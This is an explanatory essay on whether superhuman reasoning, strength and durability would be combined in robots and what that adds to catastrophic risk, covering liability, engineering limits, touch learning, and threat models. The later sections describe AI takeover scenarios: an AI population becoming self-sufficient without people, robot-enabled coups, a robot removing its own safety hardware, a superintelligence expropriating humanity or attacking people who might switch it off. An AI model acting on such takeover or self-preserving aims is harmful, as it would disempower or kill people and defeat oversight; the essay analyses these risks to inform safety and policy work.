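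A catastrophe is different because nobody can pay for it. A company that can't pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to be careful, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $10 billion, one hundredth of the total. If the disaster destroyed the courts or killed the people who would have sued, the company's expected loss would be even smaller.

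Suing before a disaster is also difficult. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are sceptical of such lawsuits, even though some AI executives say their own technology could threaten humanity. American federal courts generally require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen, and a 1% chance of a disaster at an unknown date is hard to present as one.

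Liability gives a company a stronger reason to limit a robot's strength than to limit the reasoning ability of the software that controls it. The harm a strong robot is most likely to do is local, visible and small enough for the company to pay for. Superhuman reasoning can also do harm of that size, but the harm that worries people most is too large to compensate and might be hard to trace to one developer.

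The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Developers would then pay for some of that risk before a catastrophe left them unable to pay. This works only if smaller accidents happen before the large one and courts can estimate how close each came to catastrophe. An agent that broke out of its test environment and caused modest damage might provide such a warning, but a robot that falls on a worker rarely would.

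## Do engineering limits and specialised machines remove the reason to combine all three?

Safety rules make strong robots expensive to use near people, and physics makes them expensive to build. A buyer can often avoid both costs by using separate machines. An excavator can dig, a server can reason and a light arm can sort parcels, each more cheaply than one machine that does all three. If separate machines were always cheaper, developers would have little commercial reason to put superhuman reasoning, strength and durability into one body.

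### Size, strength and batteries

If an engineer doubles a robot's height, width and depth, its mass increases about eightfold, because mass depends on volume. The cross-section of its legs, which determines how much load they can bear, increases only fourfold. Suppose a robot weighs 70 kilograms and its legs can hold up 120, so it can carry 50. At twice the size, it would weigh 560 kilograms, but its legs could hold up only 480, so they would fail under the robot's weight. Thicker legs would fix this but add more weight.

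The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, gives this as the reason elephants have much fatter legs for their size than spiders do. The four-metre Neo1 seems to follow the same rule. Atlas is 1.9 metres tall and weighs 90 kilograms, so enlarged in proportion to four metres it would weigh about 840 kilograms. Neo1 weighs 1.2 tonnes, though some of the difference may come from its hydraulics.

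The need to carry loads also limits how cheap robots can get. Computer chips became cheaper as engineers shrank them, but a robot that has to carry what a person can can't shrink much. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's guess that today's machines may be four times as large as they need to be, which might allow a fourfold cut in price. Unitree's average cost per humanoid already fell 3.6-fold between 2023 and 2025, so Brooks may be too pessimistic, unless Unitree achieved this mostly by selling smaller robots.

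Batteries limit robots in a factory less than one might expect. Atlas runs for four hours in normal use and two hours when lifting heavy loads, according to Boston Dynamics (2026). Swapping the battery takes three minutes and charging takes an hour and a half, so by alternating between two batteries, Atlas could lift for about 98% of the day. However, it can lift 50 kilograms only briefly, and its sustained limit is 30 kilograms.

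Far from a charging station, the weight of the battery matters much more. Suppose 10 of Atlas's 90 kilograms are battery (a guess), and its power use rises in proportion to its total weight. Its running time is then proportional to

*b* / (80 + *b*),

where *b* is the battery's weight in kilograms. Heavy lifting for eight hours instead of two would take a 64-kilogram battery, and the robot would weigh 144 kilograms before anyone strengthened its legs. No battery, however large, could get it to 18 hours. A machine that has to work alone in a remote place for days therefore needs an engine, a cable or much lighter duties.

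### Tough hands and soft hands

A finger that bends pushes back with a force *F* = *kx*, where *k* is its stiffness and *x* is how far it bends. If a robot misjudges the position of an egg by one millimetre, a soft finger with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre presses with one extra newton. A stiff finger, at 100 newtons per millimetre, presses with 100 extra newtons, which breaks the egg because eggs crack at a few tens of newtons. But a load of 100 newtons bends the stiff finger by only a millimetre, while the soft finger would have to bend by 10 centimetres to support it and so would drop the load.

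Some engineers therefore want robots to rely less on strength and computing and more on a compliant body, which gives way when something pushes on it. People often call this mechanical intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Inexpensive, Durable Plastic Hands Let Robots Get a Grip* describes one example, the iHY hand, whose rubbery joints let its fingers wrap around an object without a computer working out the object's shape. A motor then tightens cables that act as tendons.

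Legs can work in a similar way. Brooks points out that a purely mechanical walker can go down a gentle slope with no motor, and that people store energy in the Achilles tendon and reuse it on the next step. Today's humanoids mostly have stiff legs and keep their balance with powerful motors.

A compliant body can be better than a strong, rigid one at gripping odd shapes or walking efficiently. But drilling into steel needs stiffness, because a soft arm would bend away from the metal. Engineers can also get some compliance without soft materials. A commenter on Brooks's essay who appears to work for Agility wrote that earlier versions of Digit had fibreglass springs, but that motors and software can now imitate them.

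Boston Dynamics tried to combine strength and compliance in the new Atlas hand it showed in the autumn of 2026. The hand can carry up to 45 kilograms, according to Fakti.bg's *Boston Dynamics humanoid robot gets four-fingered hands*. Infobae's *Este robot humanoide mueve las manos como un humano* (2026) reports that its joints give way in a collision, which protects the gears. The hand has 13 independent movements, up from seven in the previous version.

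Boston Dynamics left the little finger off Atlas's hand because it would have needed more motors and power and added more places for the hand to fail. Some of the engineers had first strapped their own little and ring fingers together for a day to see what they would lose. *How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum article in which Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off". According to the IEEE Spectrum article, packing everything into a human-sized hand makes it very fragile or very expensive, and probably both.

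Mynet's *Boston Dynamics, Atlas’ın yeni ellerini tanıttı* explains that Atlas rolled two golf balls around in one hand autonomously in the demonstration video, but a remote operator controlled it when it used a drill. The video therefore shows that the hand can hold and work a drill, but not that Atlas's software can make it do so without an operator.

Soft robotic hands can be durable. *A Review of Recent Advances in Soft Robotic Dexterous Hands* (Ma, 2025) mentions textile bellows rated for millions of cycles. But touch sensors have to be at the surface, where they are exposed to wear. According to EE World's *How is the sense of touch being integrated into humanoid robots?*, this makes their calibration drift, so the robot needs software that keeps correcting for it.

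### Can robots learn dexterity from video?

When Brooks published his essay in September 2025, Tesla and Figure planned to teach their humanoids mainly by training an AI model on videos of people using their hands. He thought this would fail. He argued that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text only because engineers already knew how to capture and prepare that kind of data. Speech software, for instance, first splits sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back.

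People rely heavily on touch to handle objects. Brooks describes a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After the researchers numb her fingertips, she takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and a video of the hand doesn't record what they sense.

Brooks also doubts that the models are learning the right thing. They learn to turn each set of sensor readings directly into a movement, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expected the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Both Brooks, whose company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and the humanoid makers he criticises have a financial interest in the question.

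The first serious test came within three months. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, had proposed 15 household tasks that he thought would require robots to go beyond cameras and simple grippers. The robot company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them without force sensors, including using a key and spreading peanut butter, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. A camera near the gripper could capture how far the knife bent and the bread squashed, and the model could infer the force from that.

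This only partly counts against Brooks's claim that cameras can't be enough. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%. The training data came from people operating the robot remotely, not from the videos of human hands that Brooks was criticising. Holson also warns that the robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock.

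*T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) addresses the argument more directly. The team fitted two robot arms with touch-sensing, five-fingered hands and tested them on 12 delicate tasks, such as moving an egg and opening a lock. They trained their model on nearly 23,000 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint, then on 100 hours of robot data that included touch, and finally on about 100 demonstrations of each task. The table compares this model with rival models that had the same hands and practised the same tasks. The scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks.

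| Model | Main earlier training | Uses touch | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Rex | Videos of people, then 100 hours of robot data with touch | Yes | 65% |
| EgoScale | Videos of people | No | 35% |
| π0.5 | Data from other robots | No | 17% |
| π0.5 with touch added | Data from other robots | Yes | 6% |

When Niu and colleagues removed touch from T-Rex on six of the tasks, success fell from 65% to 42%, so Brooks was right that touch matters. The last row of the table also fits his point about preparing data, because feeding touch readings directly into π0.5 made it worse. T-Rex instead compresses the recent history of forces on each finger into a form the model can use, and uses touch to adjust a plan it makes more slowly from the cameras, which is close to what Brooks thought people do.

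But the results also suggest that he underestimated video. A model that learned largely by watching people was the best of those without touch, and 100 hours of touch data was enough to improve greatly on it. T-Rex still isn't ready for a factory. It succeeded in 96% of its attempts to turn pages but only 35% of its attempts to screw in a light bulb, while a worker at a car plant is expected to succeed 99% of the time.

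Touch sensors have improved as well. In November 2026 Chinese researchers described a robot skin with more than 10,000 sensing points that senses and interprets a contact in about 23 milliseconds, according to Chip.pl's *Sztuczna skóra zaczyna czuć* (2026). A hand with this skin held a pencil lead half a millimetre thick and pulled back from a needle. Sensitive skin is still easy to break, though. With the protective response switched off, the hand kept moving and the needle damaged some of the sensors.

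In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), Brooks kept his older forecast that dexterous hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040. That timeline still seems plausible for hands that also last for years, even if the software is ready sooner.

### One warehouse, two ways to equip it

Even with good hands, a general-purpose robot has to compete with machines that do one job well. Boston Dynamics itself sells Stretch, which unloads 23-kilogram boxes from trucks, and Spot, a four-legged robot that walks the same inspection route every day. Brooks notes that the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of simple two-fingered gripper. Using separate machines for separate jobs resembles Drexler's proposal for AI as a collection of bounded services.

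People who invest in general-purpose robots reply that single-task machines cost too much to adapt. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics startup Skild AI, argues that robots that learn from experience can change tasks without expensive reprogramming and retooling (Gordon, 2025, *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*).

Which side is right depends on how varied the work is. Suppose a warehouse has work that would take people 40,000 hours a year. Specialised machines can do the repetitive part for $6 per hour of human work replaced, but people have to do the varied part at $20 an hour. A general-purpose robot can do everything for $12 per hour of human work replaced. All these prices are illustrative, and $12 is optimistic for current humanoids, which often work at half a person's speed or less. If *v* is the share of the work that is varied, specialised machines and people together cost

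6(1 − *v*) + 20*v* dollars per hour of work.

This is more than $12 when *v* is above 6/14, or about 43%. The table also includes a mixed site, where specialised machines do the repetitive work and general-purpose robots do the rest.

| Share of work that is varied | Specialised machines and people | General-purpose robots only | Specialised machines and general-purpose robots |
|---|---|---|---|
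| 20% | $352,000 | $480,000 | $288,000 |
| 43% | $480,000 | $480,000 | $343,000 |
| 60% | $576,000 | $480,000 | $384,000 |

The tipping point depends heavily on the price of the general-purpose robot, falling to 14% at $8 per hour of work and rising to 86% at $18. But the mixed site is cheapest in every row, so general-purpose robots would replace the remaining people long before they replaced the truck unloader.

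This changes if the specialised machines are often idle. Suppose an unloader costs $48,000 a year and could replace 8,000 hours of human work. When fully used, it costs $6 per hour of work replaced, but this rises to $12 if the warehouse has only half that much unloading. If there is any less, it is cheaper to have the general-purpose robot unload the trucks too. A small warehouse with a little of each kind of work may therefore buy only general-purpose robots, while a huge one keeps its specialised machines.

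A warehouse robot has little need for extra strength, since the parcels are mostly light. A mine has much heavier work, but its heaviest jobs are also the most repetitive. A large haul truck carries more than 200 tonnes along the same road all day, and no humanoid could replace it. The more varied jobs, such as clearing a jammed conveyor or changing a worn hose, require judgement and dexterity, and are often done in places built for people. A robot for those jobs would need to reason well and survive dust and water, but it would rarely need to be much stronger than a person.

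Some awkward loads fall between these extremes. Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi, of Boston Dynamics, describe how Atlas squatted, hugged a small fridge to its body and carried it across a room. It had practised in simulation with loads of 23 to 32 kilograms. The loaded fridge weighed more than 45 kilograms, and the robot adapted by sensing the forces on its joints. For this lift, Atlas used older, tougher grippers instead of its dexterous new hands. They want Atlas to do lifts in factories that now take two people.

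### One model for many bodies

Developers don't have to build superhuman reasoning, strength and durability as one product. An AI company can train a general model for many customers, a robot maker can build a strong body, and either of them or a customer can connect the two. The case for specialised machines is about what a developer should build as a single product, so it doesn't rule out combining them this way.

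The partnership between Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind already works this way. Boston Dynamics makes the body and expects DeepMind's models to help Atlas learn tasks faster and understand the places where it works. Physical Intelligence also develops general models for robots and reports that partners are already using them on practical problems.

Copying makes teaching robots much cheaper. According to Boston Dynamics, once one Atlas has learned a task, the skill can be copied to every other Atlas immediately. Suppose it costs $100,000 to teach a robot to change a hose. That is far too much for one robot, but spread across the 25,000 Atlases Hyundai plans to use in its factories, it would be $4 each. Cheaper teaching lowers the cost of a general-purpose robot, so the robot can pay for itself even when a smaller share of its work is varied.

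Atlas robots are nearly identical, so copying skills between them is easy. The evidence on different bodies is more mixed. In the T-Rex experiments, training on videos of human hands raised a robot's success on six tasks from 18% to 45%, so some skill carries over between different kinds of hand. Adding the 100 hours of data from the robot's own hands raised it to 65%. But π0.5's success rate was only 17% across the 12 tasks after training with hands that were new to it. A general model seems to make it easier to start with each new body, but someone still has to collect data for that body.

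General intelligence doesn't replace this training. Physical Intelligence had an ordinary model of images and language practise Holson's tasks without any earlier robot training, and the model completed none of them. So connecting a model that proves theorems to a robot wouldn't by itself make the robot good at handling objects. The reasoning model would have to send instructions to another model that had learned to move. A robot's body also limits what it can do. Physical Intelligence's robot couldn't turn a shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

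These experiments used light arms and grippers, so they are weak evidence about heavy machines. An excavator may be easier to control than a hand, since its arm has only a few joints and doesn't need a delicate sense of touch. But it can do far more damage while it learns, so a developer would want it to do most of its practice in simulation.

### Delay and lost connections

A model that runs in a data centre can't control everything a robot does, because some corrections have to happen too quickly. T-Rex makes a new plan about five times a second and adjusts its grip about 20 times a second, according to Spider's Web's *Robot dostał zmysł dotyku. Teraz potrafi obchodzić się z jajkami* (2026). If a glass slips free, it falls about 1.2 centimetres in a twentieth of a second and 20 centimetres in a fifth of a second, so a robot that waited for the next plan would usually drop it. A humanoid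 that stumbles also has only a few hundred milliseconds to recover its balance.

The software that controls grip and balance therefore has to run on the robot or very close to it. A distant model can still decide which hose to change or how to reorganise a shift, because a delay of several seconds does little harm to those decisions. Driverless taxis already divide the work this way. Brooks describes how remote staff at Waymo can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, while the car steers and brakes itself.

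A robot that loses its connection loses the distant model's help but keeps the skills stored on board. Atlas practised the fridge lift for millions of simulated hours on banks of processors, then used what it had learned on the real machine. A robot underground could do jobs it had learned this way even with no connection, but it would have trouble when something unexpected happened unless its own computer could run a model good enough to work out what to do.

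The limits on delay and connection therefore rule out some uses but don't prevent the combination. A mining company could lease a strong robot from one supplier and pay another for a superhuman reasoning model because each was the best available. The AI company could forbid this in its terms of use, but the ban would be hard to enforce if anyone could download the model and run it themselves.

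## What would strong, durable bodies add to the risk of catastrophe?

A superhuman model that controls a strong robot can move objects, but a system might not need that ability to be dangerous. People have done great damage online. In 2016, for example, hackers stole $81 million by sending false payment orders in the name of Bangladesh's central bank. A system that reasoned far better than people could steal more, and pay people to do whatever it couldn't do online.

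Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Those people would already have very capable bodies. A technician, for example, can climb a ladder, feel a loose wire and heal after a cut.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the American research organisation RAND argues that causing human extinction would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident. An AI would need to aim at extinction, control key physical systems such as chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and survive once nobody was left to maintain it. It might gain control of those systems and get people's help through hacking and persuasion, but surviving without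 people would require machines that can do physical work.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from two other catastrophes, an irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose influence over their future. They argue that each step from an AI failure to one of these outcomes needs its own evidence. Robot bodies matter most at the steps where an AI, or a person using one, would otherwise need other people's cooperation.

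### Running without people

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would have to repair the power stations and data centres it runs on. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power stations. An AI that killed everyone before it could do all this would soon shut down, so even a hostile AI would have reason to keep people alive until then.

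This requires a minimum durability. Suppose a robot lasts *L* hours, and replacing it takes *R* hours of robot work, including mining the metal and making the parts. The robots then spend a share *R*/*L* of their working time replacing each other. If *R* is 1,000 hours, roughly the labour that $30,000 buys at $30 an hour, the share depends on *L* as follows.

| Working life of each robot | Share of robot work spent on replacements |
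|---|---|
| 720 hours (a month without a break) | 139%, so the robots die out |
| 5,000 hours | 20% |
| 18,000 hours | 6% |

The robots would also have to handle everything else, from power lines to chip plants. Their strength matters much less, because they could use the cranes and excavators that people left behind.

In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra expects poor software to hold robots back more than poor bodies will. Lee worries about hands, battery life and repairs, and Tesla's trouble with hands that wear out supports his concern. He saw delivery robots working well on a university campus six years earlier and expected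 them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of specialists know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chip production is a bottleneck, and that a very capable system could work out the rest by trial and error. It would have until its existing chips stopped working, which might be several years.

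Lee's best objection is about incentives. For most jobs, he expects the cheapest arrangement to be a specialised machine that does 95 to 99% of the work and a person who does the rest. Companies could automate nearly everything this way and still need one person at a mine in Chile and another to climb a telephone pole. He thinks an AI-run society would need tens of millions of such people, while Cotra thinks it might need only thousands, plus millions of robots. The number matters because an AI might bribe or coerce a few thousand people, but would find it much harder to control tens of millions.

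### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe what could happen once robots can build more robots and the factories that make them. They estimate that, with existing physical technology, such a system could copy itself about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

Suppose a million robots can do every job needed to make more robots. After their number doubles ten times, there are about a billion, or one for every eight people alive today. That takes 20 years if the number doubles every two years, ten years if it doubles every year, and ten weeks if it doubles every week.

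*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. People now consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, partly because there are too few workers to staff many more factories. If robots could staff them, the economy could reinvest far more of its output. Binder calculates that output would then double about once a year, or every 20 months if half of it went to people. Giving up fossil fuels would make the doubling time closer to two years.

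Growth would be slower at first. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years, because there are few robots and few machine tools for making them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that makers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China. The current supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would limit output to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Their estimate leaves out any help from the robots themselves, but it makes a huge robot army within months look very unlikely.

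The main danger is that one country or company could get far ahead of the others. If output doubles every year, one with a two-year lead produces four times as much as an otherwise equal rival. A country with a fifth of the world's industry could match the rest of the world combined after two doublings, if the others didn't grow. An AI that had taken control of such an economy would have the same advantage.

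Some tasks may resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This is a good argument that growth could continue, but it doesn't show that the economy could run without people. If people stopped doing their share of the tasks, the economy would stop, however large it was, so they could still have a way to halt it.

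The number of robots matters more here than their durability, as long as each lasts long enough to more than replace itself. If production doubles every year, only an eighth of all the robots ever built are more than three years old, so making them last 30 years instead of three would add little. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder similarly explains why cheap, disposable infrastructure suits a fast-growing economy.

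### Robot soldiers and coups

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. They ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit refused, where obedient robots would have complied, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. A head of state might get robots that put the leader's orders above the law. A company executive might build a secret loyalty into military robots that the military's tests failed to detect, or use superhuman hacking to seize robots an army already had. The plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

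Robots also make a plot easier to hide. Suppose a coup needs 2,000 soldiers, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of warning someone. The chance that none of them does is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. If ten people with robots could carry it out instead, the chance would be about 99%. Soldiers influence each other, so the 14% figure is only a rough guide, but a plot involving ten people is still less likely to leak than one involving 2,000.

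The argument depends on armies letting robots act without a human operator. Most of the robots Ukraine uses have remote drivers, who can refuse orders as soldiers can. Armies have good reason to be careful with weapons that might turn on them. Forethought expects some caution but thinks rivalry with another country could rush the decision. For example, an army might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state before anyone has decided which takes priority.

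Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A leader planning a coup might remove these rules, so they would work best if governments adopted them early.

In a coup, the number of robots and their obedience matter most. They need enough reasoning to fight without a human operator, but they don't need superhuman strength, because a robot no stronger than a soldier can guard a television station. The robots also don't need to last long, since many coups are over within days. Durability becomes useful afterwards, when the new ruler has to hold the country without popular support.

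### Recalling a fleet

A company that finds a dangerous fault in a chatbot can often move every user back to an older version the same day. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the robot-safety laboratory Convergent Robotics, argue that this gets much harder once robots are spread through warehouses, hospitals and homes. Somebody may have to visit each robot. If a company had a million robots in use and 2,000 technicians who could each disable ten a day, disabling them all would take 50 days.

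A remote stop command would be much faster, but it needs a permanent connection, which attackers could also use and which could expose what the robot sees in people's homes. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, suggest that robots accept software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, and keep a separate encrypted channel through which approved people can take control or order a safe shutdown. Since most humanoids have to charge every few hours, updates by cable would cause little delay. But these measures would work only if the robot still goes to the station and nobody has tampered with the receiver. Alt and colleagues warn that a robot with good hands could remove its own safety hardware.

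Batteries are a good reason to worry less. If people cut the power to its chargers, a humanoid that runs for three hours on a charge will be harmless within three hours. This works well for a few robots in a warehouse. But if a hospital's robots lift the patients and deliver the medicine, the staff might hesitate to cut the power, and they might no longer know how to do the work themselves. Alt and colleagues point out that companies redesign buildings around machines once the machines do most of the work, which makes it hard to go back.

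The difficulty of a recall depends mostly on how many robots there are and how widely they are spread. Strength matters if somebody has to reach the off switch while the robot resists, since two adults could probably hold down a 30-kilogram household robot but not a one-tonne construction robot. Durability adds risk because a robot that works for 15 years may outlast its manufacturer, and then nobody may be left to fix its software or organise a recall.

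### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose control without a coup or an attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses mostly make what people want because people earn money and spend it. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, so even dictators can't ignore them completely.

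If AI did people's work, less money would go to workers, and governments could get their tax revenue from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Two outcomes are possible even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. In the milder one, people get richer but have a shrinking say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities.

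Superhuman reasoning could cause much of this without robots, but plumbers, nurses and soldiers would still have the power to strike because others would need their work. Robots could remove that power if they were cheap enough. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. A human cleaner competing with a $1-an-hour robot could charge much more than that only if customers preferred a person. Robots wouldn't have to be strong to have this effect, but they would have to last long enough to keep their hourly cost that low.

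People can have power without working. Pensioners vote in large numbers and politicians court them, and Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and pensioners live in countries that still need their workers. Kulveit and colleagues add that using the state to share out the wealth would make people more dependent on a government that needs them less. Still, the examples suggest that countries could protect people's influence by settling who owns the machines before most people lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

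### Would a stronger AI rather trade?

Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a selfish superintelligence might not destroy people. If governments can punish theft, it gains more by trading. If they can't, but people can move to a rival AI's territory, it has to limit what it takes. If people have nowhere to go, it may still prefer to tax them, as a dictator does, because people who have lost everything produce little afterwards.

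Thompson's condition for this last case is

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

*S* is what the AI gets by taking everything now, *s* is the small amount it can take each year afterwards, and *T* is what it gets each year by taxing. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much next year's income counts compared with this year's. If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, the AI taxes if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. At δ = 0.9, taxing forever is worth 40/(1 − 0.9) = 400, while taking everything is worth 100 + 0.9 × 10/(1 − 0.9) = 190.

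A patient AI therefore spares people in this model. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expects its developers to replace it next year might be impatient.

A more serious problem is the assumption that *s* is less than *T*, which means that the AI loses income when it ruins people. Suppose it could put robots on the land and in the factories it took, and these earned 50 a year. Taking everything would then be worth 100 + 0.9 × 50/(1 − 0.9) = 550, compared with 400 from taxing. Taking everything would be worth more at any value of δ, however patient the AI was, because the AI would get more in the first year and in every year after that.

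Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. A superintelligence could make its own zinc, but it might prefer to use its computing power on harder problems and leave the zinc to people. However, it could have a cheap robot with simple software make the zinc instead. People also need food, land and energy, which the AI could use for something else. Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960, because engines did the work for less than the cost of feeding the animals.

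The argument is fairly convincing while machines depend on human labour, but it gets weaker as robots become cheap and durable. It also leaves out fear. An AI that thought people might switch it off or build a rival could attack them even if it lost income as a result. An AI that taxed humanity for ever would not cause human extinction, but it would permanently disempower people, which Carlsmith counts as almost certainly an existential catastrophe.

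### One strong robot or a million ordinary ones

One very strong robot can do only limited harm. If somebody took over a four-metre machine like Neo1, it might wreck a building and kill the people inside. But the police could clear the street, and somebody could cut its power cable.

A fleet is more dangerous because its robots can fail together. If a million household robots had unrelated faults and 1% of them hurt someone in a year, there would be 10,000 injuries, or about 27 a day. Hospitals could treat these while the makers looked for the causes. If a malicious update made the same 10,000 robots attack within an hour, there would not be enough ambulances or police, even if no robot was stronger than a person. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from acting for an enemy, whether a hostile state or an AI that nobody controls. They think the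 worst cases would involve robots that can move around, use their hands and run a very capable AI on board, since these could adapt when people tried to stop them.

Protection against one kind of harm may do little against the other. Fences and force limits protect people from a strong robot, but a weak household robot can still start a fire. Vermeer and colleagues recommend giving robots only the abilities that their jobs require, because a hacked vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. Varied software would also help. If four companies with equal sales used unrelated software, a flaw in one company's software would affect about a quarter of the robots. But skills are easiest to copy between robots that run the same software, so makers have a commercial reason to avoid variety.
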